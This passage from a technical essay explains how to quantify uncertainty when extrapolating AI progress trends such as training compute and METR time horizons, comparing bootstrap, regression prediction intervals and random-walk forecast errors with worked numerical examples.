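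| Slope (OOM per year) | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7.2 months |
| 0.8 | 6.3x | 4.5 months |

If the distribution of slopes is symmetric around 0.5, the corresponding distribution of doubling times has a long tail toward longer times. The doubling time goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero, and it is negative when the slope is negative.

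This happened when Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis without transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The central doubling time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. The resamples show that the remaining data barely constrain the rate, but the interval obscures this. Taken literally, it includes rapid progress and rapid decline but excludes very slow change in either direction, since very slow growth has a doubling time far above 34.8 months. An interval for the slope would have made the uncertainty clear because it would have included zero.

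The units can also hide how much an interval has changed. The interval from the check for correlated models is 11% wider than the main one when measured in months, but 79% wider when measured as growth rates.

Averaging doubling times instead of slopes also gives the wrong expected growth. Suppose slopes of 0.2 and 0.8 orders of magnitude per year are equally likely. Over ten years, they give 2 and 8 orders of magnitude of growth, or 5 on average. The average of the two doubling times is 11.3 months, which corresponds to a slope of 0.32 and only 3.2 orders of magnitude over ten years. A simulation should therefore store and draw slopes, and convert to doubling times only to present results. Means and standard deviations can't be converted directly, but percentiles can if every slope is positive, with the 10th percentile of slope becoming the 90th percentile of doubling time.

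Someone who has only a published interval for a doubling time can convert its ends to slopes and fit a log-normal distribution, as Tadepalli did. This suits Ho and colleagues' main interval fairly well, because its ends are a similar factor from the median (1.9 times below and 1.7 times above). But a log-normal distribution would be a poor choice for the data without transformers, because it rules out slopes that are zero or negative.

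### Resampling tasks instead of models

Kwa and colleagues bootstrapped the measurements behind the trend in time horizons. For each of 10,000 resamples, they drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then a model's attempts at each task. They calculated the time horizons and the trend's slope from each resample.

The three levels are necessary because tasks in the same family resemble each other. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), a machine-learning paper whose experiments have a similar nested structure, gives the variance of an average in such data. With F families, K tasks in each and R attempts at each task, it is

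σ²(family)/F + σ²(task)/(FK) + σ²(attempt)/(FKR)

A naive bootstrap over all the attempts divides all three terms by FKR, which makes the term for differences between families far too small. HCAST, the largest part of the original suite, has 97 tasks in 46 families, and each model made about eight attempts at each task. If the three kinds of variation were equally large, the naive interval for an average success rate would be about a third as wide as the correct one.

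The hierarchical bootstrap gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time of 207 days. Converted to a growth rate, the estimate is 1.76 doublings per year, with an interval of 1.52 to 2.20. This interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, an asymmetry that a normal approximation would miss.

The interval is much narrower than the intervals for individual models' time horizons. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. An unusually easy sample of tasks raises the time horizons of all models, which shifts the trend line upwards without changing its slope much. So Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single time horizon.

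The same procedure can resample the models instead of the tasks. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this 10,000 times in *The Customer Is the Builder*, using METR's data since 2023, and got a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154. METR resampled the tasks and got 131 days, with an interval of similar width.

This is not confirmation, because the two intervals reflect different errors, and Malo and colleagues note that theirs leaves out the sampling of tasks. If the errors were independent, their variances would add, and the combined interval would run from about 97 to 174 days. That probably overstates the total uncertainty a little, since some of the scatter between models already comes from the choice of tasks.

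### The date of a one-month time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to estimate when AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. For each of several sources of noise, they randomly perturbed the data 10,000 times. Some perturbations resampled tasks, attempts or models, some changed the task weights and curve-fit settings, and others multiplied each task's human completion time by a random error. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although the paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031.

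The slope of the trend affects the forecast far more than its starting level does. In an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes, the trend reaches a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. Halving o1's time horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

Malo and colleagues extrapolated to the same 167 hours using newer data and a fit starting in 2023. Their central date is September 2027, and 90% of their resamples fall between April 2027 and February 2028, which does not overlap with Kwa and colleagues' interval. When they started the fit in 2019 instead, they got November 2028, which is within Kwa and colleagues' interval. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of window, which neither bootstrap varied.

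Kwa and colleagues are mostly uncertain about whether the trend will change and how well it applies to real work, and these perturbations don't cover either. They think that training models to act as agents, and later automating AI research, would more likely speed up the trend, while limits on compute could slow it.

One of their own checks suggests how much the gap between test tasks and real work could matter. On a handful of real problems from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI models' success fit the contractors' times better. If that ratio held generally, an AI that could do a month of contractor work could do only one to four days of a maintainer's work. Reaching a month of maintainer work would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 1.3 to 2.4 years at the old pace. The sample is tiny, but the possible delay is longer than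 the distance from the centre of the 80% interval to either end.

### Events outside the sample

A resample contains only models that already exist. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight released later. All eight had longer time horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning for agents may explain the faster growth since 2024, and resampling earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would not have shown how well that training would work.

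A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points, so resampling observations also can't produce growth slower than the slowest pair or faster than the fastest. If the forecaster includes only record values, every later point in the series is higher than every earlier one. All the pairwise slopes are then positive, so the bootstrap gives a probability of exactly zero to a decline or a complete halt.

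Ho and colleagues write that future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or faster if interest and investment grow, but they leave both possibilities out of their interval. A forecaster who wants the simulation to include an investment crash or a new training method has to add it as a separate event and get its probability from a source other than the resampled data.

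## From uncertainty about the slope to uncertainty about future values

Most forecasting models need more than a distribution for the growth rate. They use the rate to calculate a level, such as how much compute developers will use for training in 2030, and a future level is more uncertain than the growth rate alone would suggest. The confidence interval for the trend line at a future date allows for error in the line's level as well as in its slope. It therefore covers more sources of error than the confidence interval for the slope, but fewer than the prediction interval for a single new observation.

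UT Austin's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*, a page from a guide to common statistical mistakes, distinguishes uncertainty about an average from variability around it. Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty but not the variability.

### Deriving the two variances

In this section x stands for the date, because statisticians use t for a multiplier that comes up below. The derivation is simplest if the line is written around the average date x̄:

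y = m + g(x − x̄)

Here y is the base-ten logarithm of the quantity, g is the slope and m is the height of the line at the average date. Suppose that each observation differs from the true line by an independent error with variance σ². The least-squares estimate of m is the average of the n observations, so its variance is σ²/n. The estimate of g is

ĝ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

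Each observation adds σ²(xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx² to the variance of ĝ, and these terms sum to σ²/Sxx. The errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated because the distances xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero. If the observation errors are normally distributed, the two estimates are also independent, and Penn State's *Lesson 8* uses this independence to prove both formulas below.

The estimated height of the line at a future date x₀ is m̂ + ĝ(x₀ − x̄). Its variance is the variance of m̂ plus (x₀ − x̄)² times the variance of ĝ. Replacing the unknown σ² with s², the estimate from the residuals, gives

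s²(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

The 1/n term comes from error in the line's average level. The other term comes from error in the slope, and it grows with distance from the middle of the data, not from the end.

A new observation at x₀ has its own error around the true line. That error has variance σ² and is independent of the past data, so the variance of the forecast error is

s²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

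The added 1 is the scatter of a single observation. The other two terms shrink as the dataset grows, but this one doesn't.

To get a 95% interval, the forecaster takes the square root and multiplies it by a value from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This multiplier, which is 2.26 for 11 points, is larger than the familiar 1.96 because s is an estimate.

### Eleven yearly points

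Suppose a series has one value for each year from 2015 to 2025, so the average date is 2020 and Sxx, the sum of squared deviations from that date, is 110. The fitted slope is 0.5 OOM a year and the residual standard deviation is 0.3 OOM, so a typical observation is off the line by a factor of two. The forecast is for 2030.

The standard error of the slope is 0.3/√110, or 0.029. Multiplying by 2.26 gives 0.065, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.435 to 0.565 OOM a year, or growth of 2.7x to 3.7x a year. At the central rate, the quantity grows by 2.5 OOM between 2025 and 2030, a factor of 316.

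The simplest extrapolation holds the 2025 value fixed and varies only the slope. The half-width in 2030 is then 5 × 0.065 = 0.32 OOM, a factor of about 2.1 either way.

The trend line's standard error depends on the ten-year distance from 2020 to 2030. The bracket in the formula is 1/11 + 100/110 = 1, so the standard error is 0.3 and the half-width is 0.68 OOM, a factor of about 4.8.

For a new observation, the bracketed term is 2, so the standard error is 0.42 and the interval's half-width is 0.96 OOM, a factor of about 9.1. Relative to the fitted line's 2025 value, the interval for growth by 2030 runs from 35x to 2,900x. Varying only the slope gives a range of 150x to 670x.

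The table shows how the three factors change with the length of the forecast.

| Years past the last point | Slope only | Trend line | New observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 15.9 |

The slope-only and trend-line factors differ so much because the fitted line pivots around 2020, while a slope-only extrapolation pivots around 2025. If the fitted slope is too steep, the fitted line is probably too high by 2025, and fixing the starting value leaves that error out. Drawing the 2025 level from its own distribution, independently of the slope, would raise the slope-only factor only to 3.2, because independent draws ignore the tendency of errors in the level and slope to go in the same direction.

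With more data and no extrapolation, scatter around the line dominates instead. A Penn State example uses 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser to predict the wait until the next eruption from the length of the previous one. After an eruption of 4.8 minutes, the confidence interval for the average wait is 4.2 minutes wide, while the prediction interval for a single wait is 26.8 minutes wide. In the 11-point example, the prediction interval is only 1.4 times as wide as the trend-line interval on the log scale. The line's position is therefore about as uncertain as an observation's distance from it, and a forecast needs to include both.

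### Simulations that draw only the slope

Many simulations use the narrowest of these intervals. In its 2022 projection of training compute, Epoch AI calculated each simulated path as

C(t) = C(2022) e^(g*t)

where t is the number of years since 2022. The growth rate g* varied between paths because Epoch refitted the trends to resampled data, and because it sampled a date by which growth would have slowed towards the older pace of Moore's law. The starting value C(2022) was the same in all 10,000 paths. Each refit also produced an intercept, which would have shown how uncertain the level was, but the formula has no place for it.

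For 2025, the upper end of Epoch's interval for the largest model was 1.7 times the median. GPT-4 was about twice as high as the line that Epoch later drew through frontier models. Epoch called its results "projections, not predictions", and they are reasonable estimates of what past growth rates would imply if they continued. But the intervals are too narrow for someone who wants to know how large the largest model of 2025 might be.

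In the 11-point example, if a simulation starts from the fitted line in 2025 and draws only slopes, its nominal 95% interval for 2030 would contain the true height of the line about 69% of the time and a new observation about 53% of the time. These figures assume that the regression model is exactly right, so they reflect only the uncertainty that the simulation leaves out.

Starting from the latest observation instead of the line makes the forecast worse under the same assumptions, because every run then inherits whatever was unusual about that observation. The standard deviation of the forecast error for a new observation rises from 0.42 to 0.49 OOM. (If shocks persist instead of fading, the latest observation is the better starting point.)

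A forecaster who bootstraps the trend can easily fix this by storing the whole fitted line from each resample, reading its value at the forecast date and, if the model needs a single observation, adding a random error. Without a bootstrap, the forecaster can draw the line's value at the average date and its slope independently, since their errors are independent. In the example, their standard errors are 0.09 OOM and 0.029 OOM a year. Each run should keep one slope throughout, because the errors would largely cancel if the slope were redrawn every year.

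### Which interval a model needs

Some forecasting models use only the slope. Tadepalli's conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration depend on how fast the time horizon grows, not on how long it is in a given year, so the scatter of individual AI models around the trend isn't an input.

A forecast about one particular system needs the full prediction interval, but a model that uses the average over many systems needs something close to the trend-line interval, because individual deviations mostly average out. For the average of k new observations with independent errors, the 1 in the prediction formula becomes 1/k. Averaging over ten systems in 2030 reduces the factor in the example from 9.1 to 5.1.

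Many events that AI forecasters care about happen when the best system crosses a threshold, so the average trend is misleading for them. Suppose that ten systems come out in 2030 and scatter independently around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. The best of them will on average be 0.46 OOM above the line, which is 11 months of growth. A forecast based on when the average crosses the threshold would therefore put the event nearly a year too late. If the forecaster fitted the trend to record-setting systems, the line already includes this lead, and adding it again would make the forecast too early.

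The date of a first crossing also depends on the whole path. Chatfield points out that if each month of a year has a 95% prediction interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. For five yearly intervals, that chance is at most 23%, the value it would have if the forecast errors were independent. These errors are not independent, because all five depend on the same fitted line. It is easier to simulate whole paths and record the first year in which any system passes the threshold.

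Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will exceed the training-compute thresholds that governments use in regulation. Their simulation projects the total compute available for AI, allocates part of it to training, and then separately samples the share that goes to the year's largest training run. In Epoch's database, that share was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning chose a range of 5% to 50% for future years. At their median growth rate of 4.1x a year, the tenfold difference between the ends of that range equals 1.6 years of growth, so even a perfect forecast of total compute would leave considerable uncertainty about when the largest run will pass a given size.

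Kumar and Manning's results also show that readers can't tell from an interval's name which sources of error it includes. They give a "90% prediction interval" of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They explain that it reflects uncertainty about parameters such as the growth rate and the largest model's share, but not the uncertainty from using a database of notable models only. The interval also includes some real variation, because the largest model's share has differed from year to year and the simulation draws individual model sizes at random.

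Other variables depend much less on the trend. Kumar and Manning forecast how many new models each year will be within a factor of ten of the largest one, and their median stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028. Faster growth changes this count little because it raises the threshold as well as the size of the models. A regulator who uses a relative threshold like this one has less need for a precise estimate of the growth rate.

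### Measurement error

The residual standard deviation combines two kinds of noise that Chatfield distinguishes, measurement error and natural unpredictable variability. Both make the fitted line less certain. But measurement error does not change a future system's true capability or compute, so the scatter that a simulation adds around the line should include only the natural variability.

Time horizons show why this matters, because each one comes from a fitted curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier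 than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Over the flat stretch, a small error in an AI's estimated ability produces a large error in its time horizon. Part of the scatter around the trend may therefore come from the statistical model used to estimate each point. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth itself, which they call entirely empirical.

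A forecaster who can estimate the measurement error separately can subtract its variance from the variance of the scatter. Suppose that measurement error in the 11-point example has a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. The variance of the real variation is then 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. Adding this to the variance of the line, which stays at 0.09, gives a factor of about 7.0 for the true value in 2030. If all the scatter were measurement error, the factor would be 4.8, the same as for the trend line. Without an estimate of the measurement error, the forecaster still knows that the right factor is between 4.8 and 9.1 under the regression's assumptions.

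A forecast of a published measurement, however, should keep both kinds of noise. For example, the answer to "What time horizon will METR report for the best model in 2027?" depends on METR's measurement error as well as the model's ability.

### Assumptions behind all three intervals

All the factors above assume that the true trend is one straight line and that the errors are independent with constant variance. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* adds that the errors should be normally distributed. Normality matters most for the prediction interval, because a single observation can land far in the tail, whereas an average over many observations is less sensitive to the shape of the distribution.

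Penn State also restricts both formulas to dates within the range of the data, and every forecast goes beyond that range. The intervals do widen with distance, but only because a small error in the slope of a straight line adds up over time. They don't account for the possibility that the trend bends after 2025.

Correlated errors make these intervals too narrow, as they do with a naive bootstrap. The problem is worse if shocks never fade, because the errors then accumulate with every year of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015) prefer a model with such permanent shocks for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*

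The prediction interval depends directly on the assumption of constant variance, because the added 1 stands for the average past scatter. If developers' strategies diverged and the scatter in 2030 were 0.5 OOM instead of 0.3, the factor would be about 21 instead of 9.1.

Hyndman's coverage figures showed that prediction intervals are often too narrow in practice, and Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found the same for intervals built from residuals. So for a real series like the 11-point example, a factor of 9.1 would be a sensible minimum for a single new observation.

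## Whether shocks fade or persist

The factor of 9.1 for 2030 in the 11-point example assumes that each year's error is independent of the one before. In many technologies, though, shocks persist. A chipmaker that finds a better way to make transistors keeps using it, and the next improvement starts from that higher level. If shocks persist, the factor in the same example can be about 72.

### One shock in two models

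With t as the date in years and y as the base-ten logarithm of the quantity, the fixed-line model is

y(t) = a + g t + e(t)

where e(t) is noise around the line with a constant variance. Statisticians call such a series *trend-stationary*. The main alternative is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + g + n(t)

Here each value is last year's value plus the average growth g (the drift) plus a random shock n(t). Such a series is *difference-stationary*, because its yearly changes have a stable distribution while its distance from any fixed line does not. Writing the equation out from year 0 gives

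y(t) = y(0) + g t + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

Expected growth is the same in both models, but the fixed line has one noise term for each date and the random walk adds up every shock since the start.

Suppose a shock in 2025 doubles the quantity. In the fixed-line model with independent noise, the expected value is back on the line in 2026. If the noise is correlated from year to year, the return takes longer. In the random walk, every later value is twice what it would otherwise have been.

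The same is true of future shocks. Under the fixed line, only the noise in 2030 affects the value for 2030, so noise adds the same variance to a forecast for next year as to one for 2050. Under the random walk, every shock from 2026 through 2030 affects the value for 2030. If each shock has a standard deviation of K, together they add 5K² to the variance of the forecast error. For a 2050 forecast, the shocks add 25K².

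### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond derive the full forecast error for the random walk, including the error in the drift. Suppose that the forecaster has m past yearly changes and estimates the drift by their average, ĝ. The intermediate values cancel in that average, so ĝ is simply the last value minus the first, divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is the last value plus ĝτ, and its error is

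τ(g − ĝ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in ĝ by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The future shocks contribute K²τ and are independent of the past ones, so the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

A longer historical record shrinks only the second term, which is smaller than the first when the forecast horizon is shorter than the record.

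The forecaster also has to estimate K, so the error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Measured against the estimated K², the expected squared error is (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula gives. This factor is 2 for five past changes and about 1.3 for ten.

The 11-point example has ten yearly changes. If they have a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the variance of the five-year error is 0.09 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.675. Its square root is 0.82 OOM, and multiplying by 2.26 gives a half-width of 1.86 OOM, a factor of about 72. The 95% interval around the same central estimate of 316-fold growth by 2030 runs from 4.4x to 23,000x.

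Farmer and Lafond also allow for correlated noise, by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = g + v(t) + θ v(t−1)

When θ is positive, a good year tends to precede another good one. Averaging a continuously changing price over each year can produce this pattern by itself. When both the history and the forecast horizon are long, the correction multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63, which fits their data best, the variance almost doubles. The last column of the table uses their fuller formula, which is only approximate for a history this short.

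| Years past the last point | Fixed line, new observation | Random walk | Random walk, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 72 | 260 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

The forecaster would not notice from the residuals that shocks persist. Over 11 points, a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.3 OOM scatters around its own least-squares line with a standard deviation of about 0.28 OOM, so it would look much like the series that gave 9.1.

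Persistence also matters to forecasting models that use only the growth rate. Under the random walk, the standard deviation of the estimated drift is K/√m, or 0.095 OOM a year, more than three times the regression's standard error of 0.029. The 95% interval for growth widens from 2.7x–3.7x a year to 1.9x–5.2x. The least-squares slope is about as uncertain as the simple average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the main problem with the regression is that its standard error is too small. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) analyses how least-squares estimates and tests behave after fitting a time trend to a random walk, a mistake it calls spurious detrending.

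### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They began with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They estimated the drift and K from each run of six consecutive years, then forecast every later year in the series up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

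The raw errors are not comparable, because the cost of computer memory varies far more than the cost of milk. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the K estimated from the six years of data behind that forecast and by √(τ + τ²/m), with a further adjustment for θ. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow nearly the same t distribution for every technology and forecast length. Forecasts from overlapping years are not independent, so Farmer and Lafond also simulated many datasets of the same size and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

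With θ = 0, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. With θ = 0.63, both their growth over 20 years and their overall distribution agreed well with the model. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave 0.25, which a test of the error distribution rejected. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about how errors grow with the forecast horizon, but weaker evidence about how large they are. Farmer and Lafond also say that the series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

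One and two years ahead, the errors were also somewhat larger than predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test this. The researchers also used each technology's whole history to decide whether it had improved, and dropped those that had not, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the errors for a promising new technology could be larger than those measured.

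Some of the 53 series contain clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but they contribute to the hindcast errors. An interval scaled to those errors therefore includes some allowance for trend changes, based on how often they occurred in these technologies. For solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, the method gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

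The hindcasts are also relevant to the choice of time window. Older data helped for these technologies: as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the history from 4 changes to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if the drift and K were constant.

The hardware series are the closest in the dataset to the inputs of an AI forecast. The last column of the table below gives the simple formula's result for each series, assuming ten past changes and θ = 0. DNA sequencing is included because it improved faster than any other technology in the dataset.

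| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | K (OOM) | Five-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.13 | 6.0 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 36% | 0.17 | 10.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 0.36 | 171 |

The factor of 72 is therefore not typical of hardware, because it comes from a K of 0.3 OOM, two to three times that of the hardware series. However, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement, with both in natural logarithms. At 0.5 OOM a year, this gives a K of about 0.39 OOM. That rate is faster than even DNA sequencing's, so the extrapolation deserves little weight, but it suggests that 0.3 is not unreasonably large for a series that grows as fast as AI training compute.

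### Forecasts from cumulative production

Time may not be the real cause of progress. An *experience curve* relates the cost of a product to the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far, on the theory that they learn by producing. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasts with such curves for 51 of the 53 technologies. They again let shocks persist:

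y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω measures how strongly cost responds. The expected squared error has the same two parts as before:

σ²(τ + (sum of future changes in x)² / (sum of squared past changes in x))

If production grows at a constant rate, the fraction becomes τ²/m and the formula is the same as Farmer and Lafond's. In the data, cumulative production did grow at a nearly constant rate for most products, because it fluctuates much less than production itself. The experience curves did only slightly better than the time trends, even though Lafond and colleagues gave them the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

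A model that predicts AI time horizons from compute has the same structure. While compute grows steadily, the model will fit about as well as a time trend, so the fit does little to show which is right. If compute growth then halves, the compute-based model predicts half as much progress each year, while the time trend predicts the same pace as before. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall, so a forecast of a slowdown's effect depends on an assumption that the hindcasts did not test. A compute-based forecast also needs an input distribution for future compute, and the formula leaves out that uncertainty.

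### Why the data seldom decide

Economists have argued for decades about whether shocks to national output fade. The usual statistical tool is a *unit-root test*. In its simplest form, the *Dickey–Fuller test* fits

y(t) = a + b t + ρ y(t−1) + error

and asks whether ρ could be 1. If it is, shocks last for good, and statisticians say that the series has a unit root. If ρ is 0.5, half of each shock is left after a year and 3% after five. The test treats persistence as the default and rejects it only if the estimate of ρ is far enough below 1.

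Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, applied such tests to 14 yearly US series covering roughly 60 to 100 years, including output, wages and prices. They could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, show what this means for forecasts. They fitted one straight line to the logarithm of US output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both to 1987. The two forecasts were far from each other and from the actual figure, and their error bands did not indicate how far off they would be.

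But a test can fail to reject a unit root even when there isn't one. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, fitted both kinds of model to 40 years of quarterly US output, and both fitted well. In the trend-stationary model, 85% of a shock had gone after five years, while in the difference-stationary model the shock had grown to about 1.6 times its original size. Rudebusch then simulated 10,000 datasets from each model and ran the test on them. The test gave a result at least as unfavourable to the model as the result from the real data in 15% of the difference-stationary datasets and 22% of the trend-stationary ones, so neither model could be rejected at the usual thresholds. His series had about 160 observations, far more than most AI series.

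More data can't always settle whether shocks fade or persist. Cochrane (1991), in *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, points out that any series with a unit root is the sum of a random walk and a part that fades. The random walk can be arbitrarily small, so for any amount of data there is a difference-stationary series that the test can't tell from a trend-stationary one. Spanos (2024), in *The Unit-Root Revolution Revisited*, still lists the low power of these tests (their poor chance of rejecting a false hypothesis) among the field's conundrums. For a forecaster, the size of the random walk matters more than whether it is exactly zero, because a tiny one would hardly widen a five-year interval.

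A trend break can also be mistaken for a unit root. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a line that shifts once, the standard tests fail to reject a unit root even with unlimited data. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash, he rejected a unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series. For postwar output, he allowed for a change in slope in 1973 and again rejected a unit root. On this reading, most shocks to the economy faded, the exceptions being the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock.

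Perron's conclusion depends on treating those two events as coming from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations. Zivot and Andrews dispute that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. Even if Perron is right about the past, the narrow forecast interval around his broken line is justified only if no third break comes. A random walk allows for a lasting shift in every year, but a forecaster using the broken line has to add that risk to the interval separately.

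Short series also make shocks look more temporary than they are, because least squares underestimates ρ. In Rudebusch's simulations with 160 observations, a true value of 0.95 gave estimates that averaged 0.90, and 89% were too low. He quotes an approximate bias of −(2 + 4ρ)/T for T observations of a series with a trend. For 11 points from a random walk, that would put the average estimate near 0.45, as if more than half of each shock faded within a year. The formula is crude for so few points and probably understates the bias. A forecaster who fits a line with correlated noise to a dozen points and trusts the estimated correlation will therefore tend to get too narrow an interval.

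A simpler check is to compare the scatter of the yearly changes with the scatter of the residuals around the line. The changes are about 1.4 times as variable as the residuals if the noise is independent around a fixed line, and about 1.1 times as variable if the series is an 11-point random walk. In the example, both are 0.3 OOM, so the ratio is 1, which is closer to the random walk. This is at most weak evidence that shocks persist, because a standard deviation estimated from ten or so values has a standard error of about a quarter of its value.

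### Evidence from AI series

AI data are worse suited to these tests than the economists' data. The test equation assumes equal steps in time, but developers release models at irregular intervals. Under a random walk, the variance of a change is proportional to the time between the two observations, so the forecaster can subtract the expected growth from each change and divide by the square root of the gap to put all the changes on a yearly scale. This fails for two AI models released in the same week, because a pure random walk would require them to be equally good, and they seldom are. The forecaster could combine the two statistical models, using a random walk for the underlying level and adding temporary scatter for each AI system. But the combined model has at least three parameters, and a dozen data points can't determine them well.

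A series of records can also make temporary errors look lasting. A record can't fall, so a bad year shows up only as a gap, and a lucky measurement stays in the series until a later model beats it. A test could therefore find persistence in the series even if the scatter of individual models were independent. A forecaster can avoid building this false persistence into a simulation by generating the underlying level and the scatter separately, then taking the highest value so far.

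The limited evidence mostly favours some persistence. If hardware costs followed a fixed line with independent noise, their yearly changes would have a θ of −1, since each unusually high value would be followed by an equal fall back to the line. Farmer and Lafond's estimates for the four hardware series lie between −0.15 and 0.37, which is evidence against independent noise but not against noise that fades over many years. In the time-horizon data, all eight frontier models that Malo and colleagues held back were above the earlier trend. Independent scatter alone would be unlikely to put all eight on the same side. A lasting shock could explain this, but so could a change of slope or an error in the line fitted to the earlier models.

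Shocks to training compute clearly fade in part. For example, the largest run's share of total compute fell after GPT-3. When one developer bets heavily on a single run, no one has to repeat it. But the chips and data centres behind such runs stay in use, so shocks to total compute are more likely to last than shocks to the size of the largest run.

### Forecasting without an answer

Cochrane warns against the common practice of running a unit-root test and then treating the result as certain. Even a correct result may not help, because in a short sample the wrong model can give the better approximation. Forecasters do better to ask how much the choice of model affects the forecast. One year ahead, it makes little difference, and the random walk's factor of 5.1 is even slightly smaller than the fixed line's 6.4. At five years, it matters more than anything else in the example.

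The two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the 11 points come from a random walk and the forecaster uses the fixed line, the nominal 95% interval for 2030 will contain the outcome only about two times in three, by a rough calculation. If the line is fixed and the forecaster uses the random walk, the interval will almost always contain the outcome but will be so wide that it is nearly useless. Independent noise of 0.3 OOM produces yearly changes of 0.42 OOM, which the formula turns into a five-year factor of more than 400. The second mistake may be preferable when planning for bad cases, but perhaps not when choosing between close alternatives.

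A forecaster who doesn't want to commit to either model can mix the two, as with the time windows earlier. In the 11-point example, if each model gets a weight of one half and both are centred on the same growth, the 95% interval for 2030 has a factor of about 34. If the last observation is off the line, the centres also differ, because the random walk starts from that observation. If the observation is twice the value on the line, the random walk's forecast moves up by 0.3 OOM, before any change in the estimated drift.

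The weights should reflect the causes of the shocks as well as the fit. A weight well above one half on the random walk seems right for the cost of chips, because manufacturers build on last year's process and the hindcasts support persistence. The weight could be lower for the largest training run in a given year. If the forecaster knows that much of the scatter is measurement error, as with time horizons, that error should fade in every simulated run, and neither K nor the starting level should include it.

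## When several curve shapes fit the same data

Both the fixed line and the random walk assume that average growth stays the same from year to year. Neither allows for growth that steadily speeds up or slows down. A forecaster can allow for that by adding a curvature term to the line:

y = m + g(x − x̄) + c[(x − x̄)² − q]

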